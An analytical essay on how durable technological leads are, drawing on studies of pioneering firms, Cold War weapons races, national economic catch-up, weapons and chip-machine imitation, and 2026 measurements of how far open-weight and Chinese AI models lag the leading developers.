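Surveys in the 1980s suggested that the first firm to sell a new kind of product gains a lasting advantage. In PIMS, a large database of businesses, the ones that called themselves pioneers had an average market share of about 29 percent, and almost half of them were market leaders. Glen Urban and colleagues also found, in *Market Share Rewards to Pioneering Brands* (1986), that among 82 brands of consumer goods, those that entered their markets later tended to have smaller shares.

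Golder and Tellis (1993), in *Pioneer Advantage*, identified two faults in this evidence. The databases covered only businesses that still existed, so failed pioneers did not lower the average for pioneers. They also relied on an employee to report when the firm had entered the market, perhaps decades earlier. Once the real pioneer has gone, employees of a successful later entrant can easily come to believe that their firm was first. In PIMS, 52 percent of businesses counted themselves among the pioneers, sometimes several in the same market.

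Golder and Tellis used accounts written at the time, from 450 articles and 125 books. A 1960s magazine called Howard Johnson's a "pioneer in restaurant franchising" and described its success as fabulous. A modern reader would probably think that description referred to McDonald's.

Researchers could identify the first seller in 36 product categories. They also recorded the "early leader", the firm with the largest share when the market began to grow quickly.

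| | Pioneers in earlier surveys | Pioneers in Golder and Tellis | Early leaders in Golder and Tellis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | Not counted | 47% | 8% |
| Average market share | About 30% | 10% | 28% |
| Still leading | Almost half | 11% | 53% |

Surviving pioneers had an average market share of 19 percent. Counting failed pioneers as having zero share lowers the average to 10 percent, which explains about half the difference from the earlier surveys. Golder and Tellis attribute most of the rest to the surveys misidentifying which firm was first. Their early leaders resemble the firms the surveys called pioneers, which supports this explanation.

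Early leaders in a product category entered it an average of 13 years after the pioneer. Chux disposable nappies, for example, went on sale in 1950, 11 years before Pampers. In categories that began after the Second World War, the typical pioneer led for only five years, often while the market was still tiny.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to pioneers. A firm counts as a pioneer from its first sale, but as an early leader only after it has beaten its first rivals. The figures leave out the firms that waited and then failed, so they don't show that waiting 13 years is a good plan. A pioneer that left the market may also have made good money first. On the other hand, Golder and Tellis deliberately included categories with famous pioneers and long-lasting leaders, so a random sample might have made pioneers look even worse.

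Even pioneers that survive lose the advantage of being first, though slowly. *The Impact of Leadtime and Years of Competitive Rivalry* found that, in 34 categories of frequently purchased consumer goods, pioneers gained more share when the next entrant took longer to arrive. The second entrant took more than two decades to eliminate that advantage.

### Firms that keep innovating

Other economists have counted innovations, which measure technology more directly than sales do. In *How Persistently do Firms Innovate?*, Geroski, Samiei and van Reenen studied 3,304 British firms that registered at least one American patent between 1969 and 1988, and 1,624 that produced at least one major innovation between 1945 and 1982. Very few firms in either group innovated persistently.

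Cefis and Orsenigo (2001), in *The persistence of innovative activities*, studied European patent applications from 1978 to 1993 by 1,200 to 1,400 manufacturing firms in each of six countries. They sorted firms by how much they patented and measured how often firms moved between groups. Persistence was modest overall and weakened over time. But the heaviest innovators were very likely to remain heavy innovators, and they produced a disproportionate share of the patents.

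The two findings are consistent. A count of firms gives a workshop with one patent the same weight as a company with a thousand, and most firms have few patents. Technological leaders are more likely to come from the small group of firms with many patents, where persistence is strong.

It is harder to tell whether success leads to more success. Suppose half of all firms are good at research and innovate in 80 percent of years, while the other half innovate in 20 percent, and innovating in one year does not change a firm's chance of innovating in the next. Of the firms that innovate this year, 68 percent will also innovate next year, compared with 32 percent of those that don't. This gap arises because the firms that innovate this year are mostly the ones that were already good at research, but it could be mistaken for an effect of earlier success.

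Peters (2005), in *Persistence of Innovation*, used repeated surveys of German firms to try to separate the effect of past innovation from that of lasting differences between firms, such as their employees' skills. In manufacturing, past innovation itself accounted for about a third to a half of the difference in later innovation between previous innovators and other firms, and lasting differences explained much of the rest. This supports the idea that a lead can reinforce itself, as in models of learning by doing, but simply comparing previous innovators with other firms would have made the effect look two to three times as large.

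### Races in disk drives and drug discovery

The technology race in disk drives is unusually easy to follow because storage density, the amount of data a drive stores per unit of area, is a public measure of who is ahead. According to *Is AI like disk drives?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the firm with the highest density could take a large share of the market from its competitors.

In *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race* (1997), the economist Josh Lerner studied the disk drive industry from 1971 to 1988 and found that firms behind the leader were more likely than the leader to improve on their own best drives. This is the opposite of increasing dominance and fits the replacement effect.

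Product cycles could create the same pattern even if every firm worked equally hard. If three firms take turns launching a new drive, each firm launches every three years, and each drive is the best so far, then the leader is always the firm that has just launched. It never launches again the following year, while each of the others does so half the time on average. A fair test therefore has to allow for the time since each firm's last product, as well as its position in the race.

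In *Racing to Invest?* (1994), Iain Cockburn and Rebecca Henderson used internal records from ten large drug companies to compare spending on individual research programmes. They found that a company's spending was only weakly related to that of its rivals. If the companies had been racing as in the simplest theory, a rival's progress should have made some of them speed up and others give up. A company's own research also tended to be more productive when its rivals did well.

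Drug companies may have had less reason to give up than the firms in those models. Several can profit from different drugs for the same disease, so one company's discovery need not leave the others with nothing, and it may show them where to look. But a company and its rivals can also succeed more often at the same time because a scientific advance has made the whole field easier. Cockburn and Henderson tried to control for such changes in opportunity, but nobody can measure them perfectly.

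### When old skills lose their value

Michael Tushman and Philip Anderson proposed in 1986 that how established firms fare depends on whether a new technology builds on their existing skills or makes them obsolete. Experienced airlines could use jet aircraft well because they could apply what they already knew about routes, schedules and maintenance. In cement making, the rotary kiln of the 1890s replaced vertical kilns, and much of what the operators of vertical kilns had learned was then of little use.

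Tushman and Anderson (1986) studied airlines, cement and minicomputers, and found that established firms usually introduced the changes that built on existing skills, while new firms usually introduced the changes that made those skills obsolete. The idea is related to Brezis and colleagues' theory of leapfrogging between countries. It is difficult to classify a change before its results are known, but if an observer calls a change skill-destroying because the old leaders failed, no evidence could disprove the theory.

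A large technical advance does not necessarily threaten established firms. In *Exploring the Limits of the Technology S‐Curve. Part II* (1992), Clayton Christensen found that new disk-drive firms had an advantage when the way the parts fitted together changed, but not when the parts themselves improved. A better recording head could favour established firms even if it was very hard to develop, while a smaller drive made from familiar parts could favour new ones.

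Established firms may also be slow to adopt a new technology because it would compete with their existing products. Igami (2017), in *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, studied disk-drive makers from 1981 to 1998, when the industry moved to a smaller size of drive. He estimated a model of when each firm would start making the smaller drives. Established firms could innovate more cheaply than newcomers and had strong reasons to move before them, but they moved later. At least half of the delay came from their reluctance to take sales from their own older drives.

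The difference matters to a follower because a leader that lacks the skills for a new technology may need years to acquire them, while one that is protecting old sales can decide to adopt the technology as soon as a challenger threatens those sales. If its costs are also lower than the challenger's, it may catch up quickly.

### The best firms and the rest

Since about 2000, the most productive firms have been pulling away from others. Dan Andrews, Chiara Criscuolo and Peter Gal documented this across rich countries in *The Best versus the Rest* (2016), an OECD study. They defined the leaders as the most productive 5 percent of firms in each industry. From 2001 to 2013, output per worker in manufacturing grew by 2.8 percent a year among the leaders and 0.6 percent among other firms. In services, the rates were 3.6 and 0.4 percent. Over 12 years at these rates, the ratio of the leaders' output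 per worker to that of other firms grows by about 30 percent in manufacturing and 46 percent in services.

Andrews and his colleagues suggest that new technology now spreads more slowly from the best firms to the rest. In *What Happened to US Business Dynamism?*, Ufuk Akcigit and Sina Ates reached the same conclusion for the United States. They built a model in which leaders and followers compete to innovate and followers sometimes learn the leader's technology. They used it to test which economic changes could explain several trends at once, including higher profits, fewer new firms and the wider productivity gap. Slower learning by followers explained more than changes in taxes, research subsidies or the cost of starting a firm. They also point to the growing concentration of patents in the firms that already hold the most.

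In the previous section's equation, faster growth by the leader would also widen the gap, but it would eventually speed up the followers too. Average productivity growth in rich countries has instead fallen since the mid-2000s. This fits slower copying better than faster growth by the leader, though growth may have slowed for unrelated reasons.

These studies usually infer productivity from sales, so a firm that raises prices by 10 percent and keeps its customers looks 10 percent more productive. Andrews and his colleagues found that the gap still grew after they adjusted for prices and investment in equipment, but such adjustments are rough. Their database also covers small and young firms poorly.

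Even if copying has not become harder, the gap could have grown because some firms are much better at using software. Maarten De Ridder argues this in *Market Power and Innovation in the Intangible Economy*. Software is expensive to develop but cheap to apply to more sales, so firms that use it well can undercut even rivals that understand their methods.

The top 5 percent of firms is reselected each year, which is the most important objection to treating a wider productivity gap as evidence of lasting leads. A wider gap means that lagging firms are at a greater disadvantage, but it doesn't by itself show that the same firms stay ahead for longer, because the gap can grow even if different firms lead each year.

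### Luck, hindsight and market share

Luck can make followers appear to catch up when nothing has changed. Suppose ten equally good firms each score 100 on average, with random variation of about 10 points from year to year. The best firm in any year will score about 115, and the worst about 85. The following year, both will score 100 on average, so the leader will have fallen by about 15 points and the last firm will have risen by about 15. But the spread between the ten firms will be about the same in both years. To show real convergence, researchers must find that the spread has shrunk.

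This effect, regression to the mean, can also affect estimates of how long leaders last. Sutton found that large market shares tended to fall slightly and small ones to rise. When he included this in his simulations, the expected number of fallen leaders rose from about 25 to 28, even further above the actual figure of 18. Regression to the mean therefore cannot explain why so many leaders survived.

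Hindsight creates a different problem, because people remember the giants that fell to small challengers and forget the challengers that failed. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* reports that experts on each industry checked 77 cases that Christensen and Michael Raynor had used to support their theory of how such giants fall, and found that few fitted every part of it. Sutton avoided the problem of hindsight by choosing his firms at the start and following all of them.

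But Sutton measured market share, which can stay the same while the technology changes completely. In an earlier version of his study, Sutton (2004) contrasts two Japanese industries that introduced new products rapidly. Cash register makers gained and lost large market shares as they moved ahead or fell behind technically. Margarine makers introduced dozens of varieties, but rivals copied each success so quickly that market shares hardly moved. Fast copying can therefore end a technical lead within months yet help the market leader keep its position for decades.

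Technical leadership probably changes hands more often than market leadership. Kato and Honjo (2007), in *The persistence of market leadership*, found that leaders in Japanese manufacturing kept their position for 20 years on average, but that leadership was less persistent in industries that did a lot of research. Market leadership lasted longer where production needed a lot of capital or the law allowed cartels, neither of which requires the leader to have better technology.

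Followers seem to have their best opportunity at the start of a new product generation. *Strategic Innovation and Technology Adoption in an Evolving Industry* tested a model of successive generations on disk drives from 1977 to 1997. Small firms sold their own products when they pioneered a new generation, but in mature generations they licensed their innovations to others, and leadership persisted. Irwin and Klenow found a similar break between generations of memory chips. A firm with a secure lead in today's product may therefore have only a small advantage in its replacement.

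These industries show little sign of followers giving up at the first small disadvantage. Disk-drive makers that were behind kept improving their products, and drug companies continued their programmes when rivals were ahead. But firms that decided not to enter because of the leader do not appear in the data, so these studies would miss the purest form of ε-preemption.

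## How long states have kept technological leadership

A government can keep funding a project long after a firm would have run out of money, so states that fall behind should be less likely than firms to give up. The Cold War is the best-known test, because the United States and the Soviet Union competed for one technology after another.

### Five Cold War races

| Technology | First | Second | Calendar lag |
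|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | US, July 1945 | USSR, August 1949 | 4 years 1 month |
| Two-stage fusion bomb | US, November 1952 | USSR, November 1955 | 3 years |
| Satellite | USSR, October 1957 | US, January 1958 | 4 months |
| Person in space | USSR, 12 April 1961 | US, 5 May 1961 | 23 days |
| Missile with several separately aimed warheads, in service | US, 1970 | USSR, 1974–75 | 4 to 5 years |

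Some of these lags depend on what counts as success. In August 1953, nine months after the first American fusion test, the Soviet Union tested a bomb that got part of its energy from fusion. An aircraft could carry it, while the American device weighed more than 70 tonnes. The lag is three years only if success means matching the two-stage design that both countries later adopted. Similarly, the first American in space did not orbit the Earth, and the United States took ten months to match Yuri Gagarin's orbital flight.

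A lag can also reflect a government's priorities more than its abilities. The US Army's rocket engineers could probably have launched a satellite in 1956, but the government had given the job to another team. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, the government approved an Army launch, and the Army's team put a satellite in orbit 84 days later.

*Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2014) tabulates dates like these to help judge how closely rivals might follow the first project to build very powerful AI, though its argument also depends on how fast AI would then improve. The Cold War record is weak evidence for any such estimate. None of the five races gave the winner lasting dominance, but five races in a row would fail to produce it about 5 percent of the time even if each had a 45 percent chance of doing so. This calculation also overstates the strength of the evidence because it treats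 the races as independent, when, for example, the rocket that carried Gagarin was a version of the one that had launched the first satellite.

A list of lags also leaves out races that only one country finished. American astronauts landed on the Moon in July 1969. The Soviet Union's Moon rocket failed in all four of its test flights, and the government abandoned the programme in the 1970s. No other country had landed people there by late 2026. Adding the Moon landing raises the average lag in the table from about 2.4 years to at least 11.6. The Moon race also seems to best fit the theory that followers quit, since most of the prestige went to whoever landed first.

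### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for four years, and its officials did not know how long this would last. Leslie Groves, the general who had run the American bomb project, thought the Soviet Union might need up to 20 years. In July 1949, a month before the first Soviet test, the Central Intelligence Agency still considered mid-1953 the most likely date.

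The destruction of Hiroshima showed every government that a bomb was possible. Until then, a country that started a bomb project risked spending a fortune on something that would never work. Stalin ordered an all-out effort within weeks. The American government also published the Smyth Report, an official account of its project that described the methods that had succeeded in producing the explosive material. Soviet scientists, like commercial imitators, could therefore avoid some of the cost of failed projects.

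Spies supplied much more. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and Soviet scientists copied it for their first test. In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), the historian David Holloway estimates that they could have built a bomb without this help by 1951 or 1952. On that estimate, spying took roughly two years off a lead that would otherwise have lasted about six. In 1951 the Soviet Union tested a bomb of its own design that was lighter and more powerful than the copy, so its scientists could do the work themselves.

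The Soviet Union had little uranium in 1945, and its spies could not supply any. It had to take stocks from Germany, open mines in Eastern Europe and build reactors. This industrial work took much of the four years between the first American and Soviet atomic tests.

The American lead was also smaller in practice than the word "monopoly" suggests. The United States had nine atomic bombs in mid-1946, 13 in mid-1947 and about 50 in mid-1948. None of the 50 was assembled, and assembling one took 39 people more than two days. Only about 30 bombers could carry them. The monopoly did not stop the Soviet Union from blockading West Berlin in June 1948.

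In May 1949, a committee of American officers examined a plan to attack 70 Soviet cities with atomic bombs. It concluded that the attack would destroy 30 to 40 percent of Soviet industry but would not by itself make the country surrender or stop its army from overrunning Western Europe. The American arsenal was growing quickly by then, but the United States lost its monopoly three months later, when the Soviet Union tested its own atomic bomb.

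Using the atomic bomb to stop the Soviet Union from building its own would have meant starting a war against a recent ally, just after the United States had sent most of its soldiers home. A few prominent people proposed threatening or fighting such a war, but President Truman's government did not adopt the idea. In 1946 it proposed international control of atomic energy instead, and the Soviet Union rejected its terms. The episode shows that a state may choose not to exploit a lead, but because the United States did not try, it is weaker evidence that a state could not exploit one.

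The United States kept its nuclear lead after its monopoly ended. According to estimates by Robert Norris and Hans Kristensen, who track nuclear arsenals, the United States had 299 warheads in 1950 and the Soviet Union had five. In 1955 the figures were 2,422 and 200. The ratio had fallen from about 60 to 12, but the difference had grown from 294 warheads to 2,222. The Soviet Union was still roughly five years behind, but it could now strike back, which made a large numerical lead much less useful.

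### Catching up between national economies

A bomb is a single product, while catching up economically requires learning thousands of methods. Alexander Gerschenkron argued in *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective* (1962) that starting late can help, because a backward country has more proven technology to borrow. Late industrialisers such as Germany and Russia grew in faster spurts than Britain had, and built larger plants. They also found substitutes for what Britain had developed slowly. Big banks financed industry in Germany, and the state did so in Russia.

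Abramovitz (1986), in *Catching Up, Forging Ahead, and Falling Behind*, attributes part of followers' advantage to their more outdated machinery. Suppose output per worker depends only on the technology in a country's machines, and the best technology improves by 2 percent a year. If a leader bought the best machines available 20 years ago and now replaces them with today's best, its output per worker rises by 49 percent. If a follower makes the same replacement, but its 20-year-old machines were already 30 years out of date when it bought them, its output per worker rises by 169 percent.

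But whatever made a country backward may also keep it from using the technology it borrows. Abramovitz therefore expects rapid catching up only where a country has enough *social capability*, which includes education and experience in organising and financing large businesses. He admits that nobody knows exactly what the term means or how to measure it. This makes the theory hard to test, because one can always blame a failure to catch up on a lack of social capability.

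Abramovitz examined output per hour worked in 16 countries from 1870 to 1979. Those that began with lower productivity almost always grew faster. The spread in productivity among the 15 countries other than the United States (the standard deviation divided by the mean) fell from 0.5 to 0.15. Yet the United States stayed ahead, and on average the other countries made no net gain on it over the period.

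The American lead grew in the first half of the twentieth century, partly because the two world wars did far more damage elsewhere. Between 1938 and 1950, the average gap widened by 39 percent. Abramovitz also points out that the most promising new methods of the period used a lot of capital and raw materials and worked best on a large scale, so they suited a big country with plentiful resources better than smaller followers, even those that fully understood them. After 1950, the followers had a large backlog of American methods to adopt, a better-educated workforce and more open trade, and the gap shrank quickly.

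As Abramovitz acknowledges, the sample exaggerates convergence because all 16 countries in it had become rich by 1979. In 1988 the economist Bradford De Long instead chose countries that had looked likely in 1870 to prosper, which meant dropping Japan and adding seven others, including Argentina and Chile. Most of the convergence disappeared in this new sample.

### When the leading economy changes

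The leading economy has changed more than once, and catching up does not explain why a follower would overtake the leader. According to figures that Brezis and colleagues take from the economic historian Angus Maddison, Dutch output per person was 53 percent above British in 1700, but British output per person was 14 percent above Dutch by 1820. Britain was 27 percent ahead of the United States in 1870 and 35 percent behind it in 1950.

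According to one theory, high wages discourage the leading country from adopting a new technology that is unproductive at first. The Dutch case fits reasonably well. Wages were higher in Holland than in England, and the Dutch had a strong position in shipping, banking and trade. The English, rather than the Dutch, took up cotton spinning, which eventually proved far more productive.

The American case fits the theory of Brezis and colleagues less well. They rely on Maddison's judgement that Britain's currency was overvalued when the United States overtook it, which would have had the same effect as high British wages. But American workers generally earned more than British ones in the nineteenth century, which is one reason so many people emigrated. Abramovitz's explanation seems more plausible, since expensive labour and cheap resources gave American firms reason to develop labour-saving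 machinery.

*The Rise and Fall of American Technological Leadership* (Nelson and Wright, 1992) distinguishes this early lead in mass production from a later one in science-based industries such as computers. The later lead came after the Second World War, when the United States spent far more than other countries on research and higher education. Both leads shrank mainly because freer trade gave foreign firms access to large markets and imported raw materials, and because other countries trained more engineers and did more research of their own, rather than because of American failure.

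Abramovitz wrote in 1986 that many people expected Japan to take the lead next, and Brezis and colleagues still thought in 1993 that this might be happening. Japanese output per person had risen from 18 percent of the American level in 1950 to 73 percent in 1979. But Japan's growth slowed sharply in the 1990s, and it never overtook the United States. Some slowing was to be expected once Japan had less left to copy.

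Two or three changes of leader in three centuries are too few to estimate how long such leads usually last. These leads have lasted for generations, far longer than the lags in the Cold War races, but they are leads in overall productivity. A country can have the most productive economy while others are ahead in particular technologies.

### Copying complex weapons

*Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) argues that military leads have become more durable because weapons have become more complex. A combat aircraft had hundreds of parts in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. The number of possible problems grows faster than the number of parts, because parts can interfere with one another. A thousand times as many parts means about a million times as many pairs, although most pairs never affect each other.

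Engineers learn to solve technical problems through years of testing, and much of what they learn is *tacit knowledge*, which they cannot fully write down. Even a leading state can lose this knowledge. The United States needed ten years and more than $90 million to reproduce Fogbank, a material used in its own nuclear warheads, because it had kept few records and most of the experts had left.

Gilli and Gilli compare two attempts at imitation. The first was Germany's response to *Dreadnought*, a battleship the British navy commissioned in 1906 that was so powerful it made all others obsolete. Germany had little more than a decade of experience building warships, and its navy had ignored early intelligence about the design, but it still produced comparable ships within three to five years. When the two fleets fought at Jutland in 1916, their accuracy was similar, with 2.45 percent of British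 shells and 2.3 percent of German ones hitting their targets.

China has found it much harder to match the F-22, an American stealth fighter that entered service in 2005. Chinese hackers stole about 50 terabytes of data, including designs for stealth aircraft, and China spent some $22 billion on developing fighter engines between 2010 and 2015. Its own stealth fighter, the J-20, entered service in 2017. Gilli and Gilli judged it inferior to the F-22 in stealth, engines and electronics, so the 12 years between the two aircraft entering service understate how far behind China was.

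They also argue that copying saved China little money. They put the saving at 14 to 20 percent, but the estimates they cite, $100 million to $120 million for a J-20 and $143 million for an F-22, imply 16 to 30 percent. These are also costs per aircraft, and an imitator should save mainly on research and development.

The comparison between Germany and China does not isolate the effect of complexity. Germany was inexperienced in building battleships, but its steel and chemical industries were among the best in the world. Six inches of German armour gave about as much protection as eight inches of British armour. China began its stealth programme when the only combat aircraft it could build were Soviet designs from the 1950s and 1960s. China might have needed much longer than Germany to catch up even if fighters were no more complex than battleships.

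*Correspondence* (Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues, 2019) continued the debate in the same journal, but the most useful evidence is more recent. The IISS's *Asia-Pacific Regional Security Assessment* (2024) found that Chinese combat aircraft still lagged behind American ones, though by far less than they had two decades earlier, and that the J-20 was almost certainly easier to detect than the F-22. *The Evolution of Russian and Chinese Air Power Threats* (January 2026), from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes the latest J-20 as technologically mature. China was building about 120 J-20s a year by late 2025, up from about 20 in 2020.

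China has already moved ahead in some components. RUSI reports that two of its air-to-air missiles have a longer range than any American or European equivalent in service. In May 2025, Pakistani pilots used an export version of one of them to shoot down at least one French-built Rafale fighter.

Gilli and Gilli's narrower claim, that China could not catch up cheaply and quickly, is consistent with the two decades of expensive work China has done. Their broader conclusion, that American superiority was not in danger any time soon, looks much weaker. China has been catching up partly because the United States stopped building the F-22 in 2011. China also flew prototypes of at least two more advanced fighters in 2025.

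The contrast with the Cold War races is partly due to differences in what the follower had to achieve. One successful Soviet test ended the American nuclear monopoly, whereas a fighter has to work reliably in large numbers and beat its opponents. Dates of first success are therefore a better guide to when a follower gains a capability than to when it matches the leader.

### Machines that a follower cannot buy

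A follower may know how to make something and still lack the machines to make it. Gilli and Gilli write that spies told the Soviet Union how the US Navy made its quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet machine tools were not precise enough to copy them. Gilli and Gilli do not mention that the Soviet Union secretly bought better tools from companies in Japan and Norway in the early 1980s.

Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, sells lithography machines that use extreme ultraviolet light, which can print the finest circuits on silicon chips. The Japanese firms Nikon and Canon once led the lithography industry but gave up trying to build such machines. ASML depends on mirrors from Germany and light sources developed in the United States, so even the Netherlands could not easily build these machines alone.

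The Dutch government has blocked sales of ASML's extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print advanced chips, to China since 2019. Chinese manufacturers have partly worked around the ban by using older machines to print each layer in several passes, which is slower and wastes more chips. China has also been trying to build its own extreme ultraviolet machines. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team including former ASML engineers had completed a prototype early that year. It produced extreme ultraviolet light but had not yet made a working chip.

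ASML built its first prototype in 2001, so China was about 24 years behind on that measure. But ASML's customers did not sell chips made with the technology until around 2019. Reuters reported that the Chinese government was aiming for working chips in 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. If either date proves right, China will be about a decade behind in making chips, less than half its lag in building a prototype.

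## How large the gaps between AI developers are

The leading AI developers are much closer together than the makers of advanced chips. Estimates from 2026 put the follower six weeks to ten months behind, depending on which models people compared, on which tests and on what day.

### The lag of open-weight models

The easiest gap to measure is between closed models, which developers run on their own computers, and *open-weight* models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long before each major open-weight model's release a public closed model had first matched its score. The scores come from the Progress Index, which puts models released years apart on one scale and is produced by Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models.

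The best open-weight model in December 2026 was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Its weights came out on 4 November, 64 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same level at the start of September. By 3 December the lag was 93 days, because it grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears, and then it drops at once.

A new release can shorten the lag considerably. Moonshot's earlier model, Kimi K3, was 95 days behind when its weights came out in late July. If no better open-weight model appeared before Kimi K3.1 Pro, the lag had grown to about 190 days by the start of November, then fell to 64 when K3.1 Pro came out. People who write about the gap on release day, when interest is greatest, therefore see it at its narrowest. A follower that releases a model every four months, each three months behind on release, is five months behind on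 average.

Raschka's figures for how far open-weight models lagged on release day show no clear trend. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in July 2024, and DeepSeek-R1, from a Chinese company, was 130 days behind in January 2025. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 175 days behind when it came out on 1 December 2026.

Raschka's method counts from the first day a closed model reached the follower's level. Its drawback is that the lag grows even if the leader makes no progress. Suppose the leader releases a model at level 100 in January and one at level 110 in June, and the follower reaches 100 in July. The method gives a lag of six months, but the leader has been above level 100 for only one month.

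Epoch AI, a research group, avoids this by counting from the last day on which the best model was not clearly better than the follower's. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it compared the best open-weight model with the earlier record holders on its Capabilities Index. On average, the best open-weight model trailed the leader by four months and by 8 points on the index.

The four-month figure is a low estimate of the lag. Epoch AI recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the test results, and counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 percent of these trials. If the model had to have the higher score outright, the lag would be six months. The 8-point gap in scores also suggests a longer lag. Epoch AI found in a separate analysis that the best score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and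 at that rate 8 points take nearly seven months.

### Tests that top out

Both indexes are designed to cope with benchmarks (standard tests) that have become too easy. They use item response theory, a method from educational testing. In Epoch AI's version, a model's expected score on a benchmark is

1/(1 + e^(−*s*(*C* − *D*)))

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the capability needed to score 50 percent, and *s* is how sharply scores rise around that point. Epoch AI estimates all three at once for every model and benchmark.

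Suppose two models are at 150 and 158, and *s* is 0.15. On an old benchmark with *D* at 130, they score 95 and 99 percent. On a harder one with *D* at 155, they score 32 and 61 percent. Someone looking only at the old benchmark would think the follower had almost caught up.

Replacing old tests with harder ones also makes gaps harder to track, because scores from different versions cannot show whether a gap has grown. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Claude Fable 5 a score of 60 on its better-known Intelligence Index in June, then gave that model's successor, Fable 5.1, a score of 53 on a newer version of the index in September.

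### Whether the gap is shrinking

By one measure, the top AI models have become much closer in quality. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) uses ratings from LM Arena, which ranks models by how often people prefer their answers to those of other models. It covers 422 models from 59 organisations between March 2024 and September 2026, in eight categories such as coding, mathematics and creative writing. From July 2024 to September 2026, the ratings gap between the first and tenth models fell by 53 percent, the gap between the first and twentieth by 61 percent, and the gap between the first and fiftieth by 66 percent.

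Some of this narrowing would happen even if models were no more alike than before, because a longer list has more models near the top. If ratings follow a bell curve and the number of models rises from 100 to 400, the expected gap between first and tenth shrinks by about 18 percent, well short of the observed 53 percent. A few developers releasing many similar models do not fully explain the narrowing either, since the number of developers within 100 points of the leader rose 2.4-fold.

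Raman and colleagues also examined whether developers improve most where they are furthest behind, using 106 occasions on which one of 12 developers replaced its best model. For every extra 10 points by which the old model trailed the best rival in a category, the new one gained 4.8 points more, a catch-up coefficient of 0.48. The calculation adjusts for how well each developer usually does in each category, so the result mostly reflects developers fixing their own weak spots and, to a much lesser extent, weak developers catching up with strong ones.

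Regression to the mean could produce the same pattern if some old models' ratings were too low by chance. Raman and colleagues made two checks:

- They subtracted the expected effect of errors in the ratings, which lowered the coefficient only from 0.487 to 0.480.
- They split 116,257 votes at random into two halves and rated the same models separately on each. Models that were behind in one half did seem to improve in the other, but with a coefficient of only about 0.1.

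The second check used votes from four months of 2025 and only some of the categories, but errors in the ratings would have to be several times larger to explain the result.

Neither check accounts for luck in training. A developer whose last model happened to be poor at mathematics will probably do better next time, whatever its rivals do. Raman and colleagues found that, for a given old model, a stronger rival did not predict a better replacement, which fits this explanation. The coefficient is therefore weak evidence that followers learn from leaders. The smaller gaps between ranks are better evidence of convergence, because luck would not shrink the spread between developers.

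But preference ratings can also saturate. If two models both answer a question well, most people cannot tell which one could have handled a much harder question. As models improve, this is true of more everyday questions, so the ratings move closer together even if the leader's advantage on difficult work is still growing.

Measures of calendar lag show less sign of convergence. Epoch AI's estimate of four months for early 2026 is slightly longer than its estimate of three months for January 2023 to October 2025. Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, argues that the lag is holding steady at about six months. Lambert works on open models, and had expected the richer closed developers to pull further ahead. He writes that every four to six months, a new open-weight model prompts talk of a closing gap. That would be expected if people look at the gap mainly on release days.

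Lambert also thinks public benchmarks make trailing developers look closer to the leaders than they are, because developers can tune their models to the tests. Results from private benchmarks, which keep their questions secret, support this view. In the first half of 2026, open-weight models were roughly four to six months behind on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on private ones. Part of the difference may arise because testers, to protect their questions, often run open-weight models through outside companies, whose set-ups may lower the models' scores. Even so, the private results are probably the better guide to how a model handles new problems.

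### American and Chinese models

Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so the gap between the United States and China is largely the same as the gap between closed and open-weight models. According to Epoch AI, every model to lead its index since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14.

Other estimates vary widely. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, on nine benchmarks. Digital Today reports that the model was about level with OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) compared Kimi K3 with American models on two indexes. Stanford University's AI Index called the gap "effectively closed", according to Business Today (2026).

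| Chinese model | Measure | Estimate from | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model, average since 2023 | Capabilities Index | Epoch AI | 7 months |
| Best model, March 2026 | People's preferences | Stanford | 2.7 percent |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | Nine benchmarks | CAISI | 8 months |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Intelligence Index | *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* | 1.5 months |
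| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Capabilities Index | *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026 | Progress Index | Raschka | 2.1 months |

Stanford's percentage means very little. As Raman and colleagues point out, only the differences between models' preference ratings are meaningful. If the leader is rated 1,500 and its rival 1,460, the gap is 2.7 percent, and the rating formula predicts that people will prefer the leader's answer about 56 percent of the time. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would leave all such predictions unchanged but would shrink the gap to 1.6 percent.

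The choice of model explains much of the difference between CAISI's estimate and the lower ones. On Epoch AI's index, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored just below GPT-5, so it was at least eight and a half months behind when it was released, close to CAISI's figure. But Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released four days earlier, scored higher and was only five to six and a half months behind.

The estimates of Kimi K3's lag differ because they use different indexes. Tests of short coding problems and of *agents*, AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps, make up 58 percent of the Intelligence Index. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* treats that index as a measure of everyday usefulness and prefers Epoch AI's index for general capability. The article used a preliminary Epoch AI score for Kimi K3. Epoch AI later raised the score by almost two points, but it still falls between the scores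 of two OpenAI models from February and March 2026, so the estimated lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months does not change.

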